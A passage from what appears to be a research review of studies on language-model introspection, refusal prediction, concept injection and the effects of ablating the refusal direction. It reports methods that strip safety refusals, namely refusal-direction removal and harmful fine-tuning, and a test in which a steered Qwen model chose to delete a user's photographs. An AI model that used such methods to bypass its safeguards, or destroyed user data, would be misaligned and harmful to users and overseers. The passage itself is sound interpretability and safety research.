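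The probe is an outside classifier that ends the reply, so the model itself doesn't refuse. Its results show that the harm signal is present even when the model doesn't act on it. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, for example, reinserting the header was less effective, but the probe still stopped nearly every harmful reply. The probe also rarely raised false alarms. It flagged 0.4% of replies to XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, while asking the model flagged 20.6%.

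Gemma almost never broke off a harmful reply unprompted, but when asked, it identified at least 95% of the same replies as harmful. It could still recognise the harm and say so, but the link between recognition and refusal had failed.

Still, this doesn't require self-monitoring. Anyone who reads 500 tokens of harmful instructions can tell that they are harmful, and IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate classifier, flagged 95.6–99.6% of these replies. Harm may be easier to detect later in a reply simply because there is more harmful text to read.

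The harm signal also persists after training that removes refusal. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the header probe still stopped about 90% of harmful replies in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their harmfulness signal. Both results concern undoing safety training, so they don't show how that training originally affected the harm signal.

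### Predicting refusals in advance

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked a model to predict whether it would refuse a request and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The model then replied to the same request in a fresh context, with no record of the prediction. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from educational questions to clearly harmful requests. With paraphrases, they produced 3,754 data points across four models.

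| Model | Correct (%) | $d'$ | Criterion | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

A negative criterion here means the model predicts refusal too readily. Both $d'$ and the criterion matter. Llama's $d'$ was slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, but Llama predicted so many refusals that a fifth of its predictions were wrong.

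Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Sonnet 4.5's error was 0.017, or under 2 percentage points, compared with almost 22 points for Llama. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama gave its top rating to 79.1%, but only 76.3% of those were correct. Llama's less confident predictions must have been correct about 94% of the time, more often than its most confident ones.

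Accuracy and calibration improved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, a change Gondil describes as a generational improvement. But $d'$ fell slightly, so the newer model was no better at telling requests it would refuse from requests it would comply with. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times. Sonnet 4.5 no longer leaned towards predicting refusal, and this change of criterion can account for the gain in accuracy.

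All four models were less accurate on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. On requests with a refusal rate of 20–40%, accuracy ranged from 55.6% for Llama to 77.8% for Sonnet 4.5. The best fixed prediction for such requests is right only 60–80% of the time. For example, if a model refuses a request 30% of the time, always predicting compliance is right 70% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore close to the highest accuracy possible without anticipating how each paraphrase would affect its response.

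The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%. These models often decline part of a request and offer something else, so some of their apparent errors may come from a mismatch between the model's and the experimenter's definitions of "refuse".

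### Introspection or knowledge of refusal policies

A model could predict most of its refusals without examining itself, by judging how harmful a request is and knowing that chatbots refuse very harmful ones. Gondil's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate these predictions would be. The models refused 0.3% of borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of "likely harmful" ones (level 4). Level 3 makes up a third of the requests and each other level a sixth. If the models answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, a predictor that can tell the levels apart would be right about 93% of the time by predicting compliance up to level 3 and refusal above it.

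Sonnet 4 matched that figure, GPT-5.2 and Llama fell below it, and only Sonnet 4.5 exceeded it, by about 3 points. The estimate is rough because refusal rates differ between models. But it shows that a high $d'$ on this test is weak evidence of introspection, since most of the requests are easy.

The errors also suggest that the models were judging harm. Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of level 4 requests and 9.0% of level 3 requests, and in nearly all its errors it expected to refuse but then answered. The strongest predictor of errors, though a modest one, was the harm rating the models gave along with their predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's judgement of harm does not always match whether it refuses, so a model that relied on its harm signal would sometimes expect to refuse requests that it then answered. A model with access to its own refusal signal should do better on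 these requests.

One way to test whether a model is introspecting is to compare its predictions about itself with those of a classifier that sees only the input. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained classifiers to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt text alone. Gondil's study has no such comparison, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why it matters. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models or better. In one task, Gemma 3 27B had scored 48% and the classifier scored 57%.

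A stricter test compares a model with another model trained to predict it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give was even, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, which suggests that Llama had information about itself that the training examples did not contain. Before this training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they failed to predict longer outputs such as stories. Refusal should be much easier to predict, since it usually depends on the first few tokens.

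If Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it, that doesn't prove introspection, because GPT-4o may differ from Llama in ways that training on examples can't make up for. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore used comparison models with nearly identical knowledge, and the advantage disappeared. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge how much randomness had gone into generating a sentence. Barez and colleagues report that models judged their own randomness setting no better than those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, but that this need not involve any awareness of their own processing.

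Knowledge of a policy shared by all chatbots probably doesn't explain everything either, because models describe their policies differently. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models stated their safety rules for 45 categories of request, and all four gave the same type of rule for only five categories. But a model's stated rules can be a poor predictor of its behaviour. DeepSeek scored only 0.264 for consistency with the rules it called absolute, compared with 0.777 for o4-mini. Models may predict a specific refusal better than they can state a general rule because the request itself activates the harm signal.

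A further test would be most useful with requests that one model refuses and another answers. If both models had seen the same examples of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, and Sonnet 4.5 still predicted its own refusals of these requests better than GPT-5.2 predicted them, common knowledge about chatbots could not explain the difference.

Another test is to change a model's behaviour and see whether its predictions about itself change to match. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model further, and its predictions tracked its new behaviour on simple tasks. Removing the refusal direction would allow a similar test for refusals. A model that monitors itself should start to predict compliance, while one that relies on a learned policy should keep predicting refusals. In Arditi and colleagues' single example, Llama-3 8B still predicted that it would refuse after the direction was removed.

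## Detecting injected concepts with and without the refusal direction

Concept injection is a good test of whether refusal interferes with self-monitoring because removing the refusal direction doesn't change the right answer. It is also the only test so far in which researchers have asked the same model a harmless question about its internal state before and after removing its refusal direction.

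### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In a separate conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

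Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model steered towards bread will tend to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the best strength (the number that multiplies the vector). The released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

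In some of the failures, the model seems to have detected the concept but not reported it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey suggests that a refusal impulse could have kept the model from reporting a detection. But an injected vector can also make the model write a word without detecting anything unusual, so the example fits both explanations.

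His comparison of differently trained models is also suggestive. Anthropic has unreleased "helpful-only" versions of its models, with the same pre-training as the released ones but post-training designed to avoid refusals. Some older released models were reluctant to take part in the exercise, and their helpful-only versions did better. Other helpful-only versions often claimed to detect thoughts on control trials. Base models also gave many false positives, and none detected injections better than chance. Helpful-only training puts less emphasis on both honesty and harmlessness, so we can't attribute these differences to refusal alone.

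### The yes-bias objection

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. A lack of false positives on control trials doesn't rule this out, because those trials contain no injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Victor Godet on Mistral-22B, in which steering raised the score of "yes" about as much for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 as for the question about injected thoughts.

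Lindsey had checked whether injections simply make Opus 4.1 say yes more often by asking it unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". At the strength used in the main test, they did not. He also checked whether the model claimed to detect a concept just to have an excuse to talk about it. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

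Lederman and Mahowald used harder controls in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, with questions worded much like the original. When they asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection, at many layers it answered yes about as often as when they asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where these rates differed, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands on 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3%. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than either. The bias toward answering yes can therefore be large, but at some layers it doesn't account for all the detections.

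Lederman and Mahowald also found that a correct name is weaker evidence than it seems that the model identified the injected concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. The model apparently detected something unusual without identifying it. It may name the right concept mainly because the injection continues while it writes and makes that word more likely.

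Asking a model where a concept was injected, instead of asking for a yes or no, avoids the objection more directly, because a general readiness to report something wouldn't help the model pick the right position. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model for the label, or "none" if there was no injection. They scored only the first token of the answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

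These models were less cautious than Claude, naming a position on 11% to 37% of trials without an injection. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so the success rates show that models can do the task but don't measure how well they would do on randomly chosen concepts.

### Removing the refusal direction from Gemma

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts and that refusal mechanisms produce these denials. They tested Gemma3-27B on 500 concepts, with and without its refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome at strength 2.

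| Outcome | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 10.8 | 63.8 |
| Detected it and named the concept | 4.6 | 24.1 |
| False positive | 0.0 | 7.3 |

The researchers computed the refusal directions from harmful and harmless instructions, which have nothing to do with a model's inner states. But a direction found with harmful prompts can evidently affect what a model says about itself, so a link between refusal and self-reports is plausible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed a safety direction from an older Gemma model, which then also stopped refusing over half of the requests that treated it as a person.

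The comparison uses strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. The original model did much better at strength 4, detecting 38% of injections with no false positives, so the table shows the effect of ablation at a strength where the original model performed poorly. Incoherence is unlikely to have inflated the result, since the judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect.

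The ablation was also more elaborate than the standard one. The researchers used a separate refusal direction for each of Gemma's 62 layers and divided the layers into 14 groups, each with its own weight for how much of the direction to remove. An automated search tried 500 combinations of weights and scored each on how harmful and how coherent the model's replies to harmful prompts were. Detection wasn't part of the score, but an edit with so many adjustable weights could still change more than refusal.

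A simpler ablation, which applied one weight to all layers, gave similar results in Gemma and four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose the smallest weight that got past at least 30% of refusals on ten harmful prompts, then measured the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. At the best combination of layer and strength, the gain in this measure ranged from 14.6 percentage points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma. Reporting the best combination favours settings that scored well by chance. The average gain at strength 2 was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo.

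Removing a random direction of matched size left most settings at or below the original model's score. This control is important because, in the study of prefilled replies described earlier, removing random directions sometimes had as large an effect as removing the refusal direction. However, the replication had only ten control trials per setting, and a model with a true false-positive rate of 7.3% would produce no false positives in ten trials almost half the time.

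### Better detection, or a greater readiness to say yes?

The ablated model answered "yes" more often both with and without an injection, so its criterion must have changed. Its sensitivity may also have changed, but determining that requires a number that is hard to measure.

With a detection rate of 63.8% and a false-positive rate of 7.3%, the ablated Gemma has a $d'$ of

$$z(0.638) - z(0.073) = 0.35 - (-1.45) \approx 1.81$$

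The formula can't use a false-positive rate of zero, which was the rate measured for the original model, but the model's true rate was presumably small but nonzero. The prompts numbered the trials from 1 to 10, and Macar and colleagues report that some numbers outside this range triggered false detections. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made the model detect apples. The table shows $d'$ and the criterion for two possible true rates.

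| Model | False-positive rate | $d'$ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% (assumed) | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Original | 0.1% (assumed) | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Ablated | 7.3% (measured) | 1.81 | 0.55 |

If the original model falsely reports a thought in 1 of 200 control trials, ablating the refusal direction raised its sensitivity by about a third. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, sensitivity did not rise. The break-even false-positive rate is about 0.12%, and showing that the true rate is lower would take about 2,600 control trials without a false positive. Under either assumption, the criterion (the threshold for saying yes) fell by at least 1.3, which could account for most of the rise in detection from 10.8% to 63.8%.

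The same problem affects the measure used in the replication. At a constant $d'$ of 1.81, a strict criterion gives 10.8% detections and 0.1% false positives, a difference of 10.7 points. A looser criterion gives 63.8% and 7.3%, a difference of 56.5 points. The difference can therefore grow by more than 45 points without any change in sensitivity.

The rise in correct naming doesn't settle whether the new detections are real. The original model named the right concept in 43% of its detections and the ablated model in 38%. The injection continues during the reply, so even a model that said yes at random is likely to name the right concept. When the researchers wrote the "yes" for the original model and let it continue, it named the concept 57.7% of the time at strength 4.

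These estimates of $d'$ are rough because the formula treats all injections as equally detectable. At strength 4, the original model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. A better method would record how strongly each version favors "yes" on every trial, then calculate how often an injection trial ranks above a control trial. This measure doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes". Asking the ablated model whether it has hands during an injection would show whether ablation also makes it more open to suggestion.

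Whichever false-positive rate is right, the results are evidence against the idea that Gemma had lost the ability to detect injected concepts. Before the ablation, it could distinguish injection trials from control trials but rarely reported the difference. After the ablation, it reported most of the injections, but also reported injections in some control trials. We would expect this pattern if a reluctance to say yes had been suppressing its reports. It is still uncertain whether information that previously failed to reach the answer now does.

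### The circuit behind detection

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma arrives at its answer. They used transcoders, networks that imitate the model's MLP layers with a large set of more interpretable features, of which only a few are active at a time. They describe a circuit that works as follows:

1. The injected vector activates features they call evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection.
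2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers.
3. The gates promote the answer "No" by default, so suppressing them allows the model to report a detection.

The most important gate is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". In the injection test, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the researchers add or subtract more of a concept vector. The model's answer therefore depends on the size of the injection as well as its direction.

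Each of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers responds to only some injections. One responds to geological terms and helps detect "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of topic. No small group of them is essential, but together they have a large effect on the gates. Switching them all off roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

The gates maintain the model's default "No", and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset up to 200 gates during an injection to the values they have without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Intervening on the features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no measurable difference.

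This is further evidence against a simple yes-bias, which would work by promoting "Yes". A test with pairs of concepts that the model detects well also provides evidence against it. The researchers injected the difference between two concept vectors, and then its exact opposite. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. If detection depended on a push along a single direction, at most one of the two opposites could trigger it.

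The gates are much weaker in base Gemma. Changing single components of the base model had no clear effect on detection, while in the chat model one MLP layer stood out. The circuit therefore seems to develop during post-training. Removing the refusal direction leaves the circuit in place, with the same gates and the same important layer. The main axis along which concept vectors differ also separates detected from undetected concepts, and its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.09.

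These results suggest that refusal and detection use largely separate mechanisms, which fits the second step of the argument under test. They do not explain why detection rose so much after ablation even though the gates were still there. Some evidence carriers were less closely tied to detection in the ablated model, and the researchers suggest that ablation may open other routes for the evidence. A near-zero cosine does not rule out such indirect effects, as explained earlier.

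Zou and colleagues also find evidence of a gate, but in different components. In their ten-position task, a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. Resetting the 32 gate heads suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the location. But Macar and colleagues found that switching off whole attention layers barely affected detection in Gemma3-27B. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, because naming a position requires the model to move information between tokens, which attention does. There is good evidence for a stage that controls whether the model reports, but no agreement on which components carry it out.

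### Preference training creates the ability

To find out when detection emerges, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After pre-training and after supervised fine-tuning, the model often claimed to detect an injected concept but didn't distinguish injections from controls. DPO, the preference method described earlier, was the first stage at which false positives fell to nearly zero while some true detections remained.

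The researchers then did their own short training runs with 5,000 preference pairs, starting from the fine-tuned version. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate at strength 4, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one.

| Training | Detections minus false positives |
|---|---|
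| None (published fine-tuned version) | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO without safety data | +11.5 |
| DPO on safety data alone | +3.8 |

The benefit seems to come from comparing a better reply with a worse one, since training the model to imitate the better replies did not help. A different training objective that also contrasts the two replies worked about as well as DPO. The comparison may help because it teaches a model what not to say, including unsupported claims. Avoiding such claims matters because a reported detection is informative only if the model normally says no when no concept has been injected.

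When the researchers trained on one type of data at a time, safety data gave the lowest score, 3.8 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero given the margin of error of 2.7 points. The other types scored between 6.5 for standard language tasks and 14.9 for multilingual data. But leaving safety data out of the full mix lowered the score slightly more than leaving out code, mathematics or science did.

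The rows with and without safety data come close to the clean test proposed at the start, in which two models differ only in their safety data. The result was 14.4 points with safety data and 11.5 without, a difference within the margins of error. So in this small experiment, safety data did not interfere with detection. But the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which may have included refusals, and runs this short can't reproduce the full safety training of a commercial model.

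Given these results, the third step of the argument also needs correcting. The base models showed no sign of this kind of self-monitoring, so it didn't "survive" post-training but was produced by it. Post-training also produced a default answer that often hides the self-monitoring.

In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues weakened that default answer without removing any direction. They trained five finished chat models, again with DPO, on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply said the model has internal states and the other reply denied it. At strength 2, this training improved detection in four of the five models. A milder version, in which the preferred reply claimed only some functional counterpart of human feelings, improved it in all five. False positives stayed near zero. Training for an emotional style raised false positives sharply, and training for a tentative style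 had no effect.

This is better evidence for suppression than the ablation, since detections rose with little sign that the models had become more likely to say yes in general. It also identifies the cause of the suppression more precisely. The models had learned to deny having internal states, which is a different habit from declining to help with a crime, though the two may share some mechanisms.

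### A signal that fades before the output

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that a model detects injected concepts even though it almost never reports them. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The only remaining trace was in the cache, where a transformer stores its computations on earlier tokens for later use. Because the injection had ended and the text of the first exchange was fixed in advance, the model couldn't respond to a continuing disturbance or find the answer in its own text.

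With the ordinary prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If these probabilities are treated as response rates, $d'$ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2, which a shift in criterion can't explain. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so it already had the capability but didn't show it with the ordinary prompt.

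The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Injection and control runs began to differ around layer 48 of 64. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, and it shrank sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late decline in two larger models.

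On control questions with clear answers, injections shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points. The shift was as large as 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on questions about the injection was 39.1 points, so the model's uncertainty may account for part of the effect but probably not all of it.

Safety training may explain the late decline, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this. They also consider that claims of introspection by an AI are rare in ordinary text, or that the model defaults to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. The document helped Qwen2.5-72B but cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If the document only removed a learned tendency to avoid such claims, it should have helped Llama as well.

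Researchers also disagree over whether any of these experiments show introspection. Singh and colleagues found that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input, which suggests that the models have a general anomaly detector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't establish that the model monitors its own thinking. This disagreement matters less for the question of interference, since an anomaly detector that responds to internal states is still a form of self-monitoring in the limited sense used here.

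### A state that models don't report

If trained denials were the main obstacle, removing them should let models report other internal states too. Ferrara (2026) tested this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* with a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. He added it to the activations of three Llama and Qwen models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed.

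The models almost never named pain. Qwen2.5-32B did so in none of 2,880 trials. In a second version of the test, the direction stayed active during both the question and the answer. The models still named pain at most 1.9% of the time at about the dose used in earlier work. Yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy just before the report. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it chose deletion in at least 80% of trials under the pain direction and at most 29% under the sadness direction.

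Ferrara also tested Qwen with an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that removes its trained denial of having feelings. The model still didn't name the pain. Its answers shifted towards a single non-emotional option in every condition, including trials in which he had changed nothing. This looks like a change in which answers the model tends to give, without any new access to its state.

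These results don't contradict the ones from Gemma, because naming a state is harder than noticing a disturbance, and two of the three models were much smaller. But they limit how much suppression can explain. Weakening Gemma's tendency toward denial revealed a working detector. In the Qwen models, the information was present, but nothing seems to have connected it to the models' reports until Ferrara trained a further adapter to do so.

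### Disowning words the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested self-monitoring by prefilling the model's answers. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the prefilled word, Opus 4.1 gave that answer less often and sometimes made up a reason for choosing the word. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with an earlier representation of what it was about to output.

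Injections slightly past the middle of the network affected this comparison most, while detection of injected thoughts peaked two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms support the two abilities, so improving one may not improve the other.

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that improved Gemma's detection of injected concepts but made it worse at recognising prefilled replies as not its own. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. On a separate test, the share of prefilled replies that the model recognised as not its own fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. False alarms also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%, but $d'$ still dropped from about 1.2 to about 0.9. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive, so that it claims any reply as its own.

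Removing the refusal direction may have a similar effect. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it, six models largely stopped distinguishing harmful prefills from their own replies. Before the removal, the models' reasons for disowning the prefills were often about safety. A failure of safety protocols appeared in 53.1% of the Gemma models' reasons, and a policy violation in 51.1% of the Llama models' reasons. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Three Qwen models that often disowned a prefill as unintended almost always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply.

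Both sets of ablation experiments included Gemma 3 27B. Without its refusal direction, the model more often reported detecting an injected thought, which was usually correct. It also more often reported that it had meant to write a harmful prefill, which was wrong at least about where the words came from. In both cases, the model agreed more often with what the question suggested. A greater tendency to agree would raise the score on the first test and lower it on the second, even if what the model can detect about itself had not changed.

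## Claims to have a mind and the ability to reason about minds

Questions about a language model's mind can show whether refusal training changes its self-reports, and whether the change spreads to related abilities. They can't measure how accurate those reports are, because nobody knows whether a language model is conscious. Concept-injection experiments can measure accuracy, because the experimenters know which concept they injected.

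Theory of mind, the ability to infer and predict what others believe, want or know, is most obviously at risk. It differs from mind attribution, which is saying that something has mental states at all. Someone can be good at guessing what a colleague believes without having a view on whether fish feel pain. But some scholars think people extend their theory of mind to animals and objects when they treat them as having minds. If the two are also linked in language models, training a model to deny having a mind could make the model worse at understanding people.

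### Removing refusal from three models

A group based largely at Google tested this in two studies. The first, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, appeared in March 2026. In July, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reported further experiments on the same models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B).

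The researchers used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction for each model from 260 harmful and 260 harmless instructions. They then gave the models a questionnaire with and without that direction. The models rated, for example, to what extent a car has free will or a cheetah experiences emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). Five more questions were about whether the model itself is conscious, is sentient, is an agent, is a person and has a soul. Each model answered every question 100 times. The table gives average ratings across the three models alongside those of 500 US adults. It also includes a second intervention, the consciousness vector, discussed below.

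| Rated for having a mind | Original | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

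Removing the refusal direction raised every rating, and every increase except the one for humans was statistically significant. Belief in ghosts, astrology and other supernatural things also rose, from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models attribute less mind to non-human things than people do. Their comparison with human ratings supports this only for animals. The original models attributed about as much mind to chatbots, technology and natural things as people did, and removing the refusal direction raised those ratings far above the human average.

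The averages also hide large differences between the models. The next table gives ratings before and after the removal.

| Model | Itself (average of five questions) | "Are you conscious?" | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.6 → 7.6 | 1.88 → 7.56 | 3.02 → 5.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.7 → 6.0 | 5.34 → 6.29 | 6.23 → 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 → 0.8 | 0.00 → 0.15 | 2.92 → 4.12 |

About three-quarters of the overall rise in self-attribution comes from the smallest model. Gemma-2-9B kept denying that it was conscious, sentient or a person. Most of its small rise came from the question about being an agent, which the prompt defines as having states like beliefs and desires that explain one's actions. Its answers also depend on the format. In the March paper, removal raised its consciousness rating by 1.97 points when it reasoned before answering, but by only 0.22 when it answered directly.

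### More belief in minds, or more agreement?

Agreement raises the score on every question in these questionnaires, so a model that had simply become more likely to agree would appear to attribute more mind to everything.

This is a real risk with such questionnaires. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 open models a questionnaire about their inner lives that included pairs of opposite statements, to catch models that agree with both. The tendency to agree correlated at about 0.6 with the models' raw scores. Kim and colleagues' mind-attribution questions have no such check. Their study also did not test the effect of removing a random direction, a control that made a large difference in the study of prefilled replies.

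Some of the results don't look like a uniform push towards "yes". Belief in witches rose by 0.73 points, but belief in the Loch Ness monster rose by only 0.10. Ratings of humans also hardly rose, although they were already high. A tendency to agree probably explains part of the effect, but we can't tell how much.

### The consciousness vector

Kim and colleagues suspected that refusal training suppresses a model's claims about its own consciousness, and that this lowers its ratings of other things. To test this, they used difference-in-means to build a consciousness vector from 3,096 examples in which a model affirms or denies being conscious. Adding this vector at a single layer changed the ratings in the same direction as removing refusal, but by about twice as much.

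The rise in self-attribution was partly guaranteed, because the researchers only considered vectors and strengths that raised it by 2 to 7 points on a separate set of questions. The other ratings are more informative, but they give little evidence that the vector restored human beliefs. With the vector added, the models rated technology, such as televisions, almost as highly as humans (6.82 versus 7.11).

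The evidence for more human-like answers comes mainly from 95 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The KL divergence between people's answers and the models' fell by 0.31 when the researchers removed the refusal direction and by 0.83 when they added the consciousness vector. But this measure heavily penalises a model that is very sure of one answer. If 70% of people answer yes and a model puts 99% of its probability on yes, the divergence is about 0.78. A model with no view, which puts 50% on each answer, has a divergence of only 0.08. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models becoming less certain. Uncertainty can't explain all of it, because the models' preferred answer to some questions changed. On life after death, they went from leaning strongly towards no to leaning towards yes, as most people do.

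Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, raises a more basic objection. The researchers built the vector from statements about consciousness, so it represents a disposition to make such statements. Adding the vector shows that this disposition affects what the model says, but not that the statements depend on a conscious state or any other state they describe.

### Theory of mind after the interventions

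Two of the theory-of-mind tests use short stories. In MoToMQA, the model judges whether statements about the characters are true, such as that Arthur wanted to help his colleague Marta. In HI-ToM, characters move objects between containers and sometimes mislead one another, and the model must track who believes what. The table gives the July results, with the change in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval.

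| Test | Original accuracy (%) | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | 78.6 | −1.4 (−6.0 to +3.2) | −4.3 (−11.4 to +2.8) |
| HI-ToM | 40.5 | +0.2 (−1.8 to +2.1) | −6.8 (−10.1 to −3.5) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.1 | 0.0 (−1.7 to +1.7) | −2.1 (−4.5 to +0.2) |

Removing the refusal direction caused no statistically significant change in theory-of-mind scores, but a small test can easily miss a real loss. MoToMQA has only 70 questions about mental states, and the interval for its change in score includes a loss of 6 points. To show that two scores are equivalent, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then check that every difference in the interval is smaller. If a loss of 3 points would matter, HI-ToM passes this check but MoToMQA doesn't.

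The March results are less precise. When the models reasoned before answering, removing refusal lowered HI-ToM accuracy by 4.2 points, with an interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1. When they answered directly, accuracy rose by 2 points. Neither change was significant. Together, the two studies are good evidence that removing refusal doesn't cause a large change in theory of mind, but a small one remains possible.

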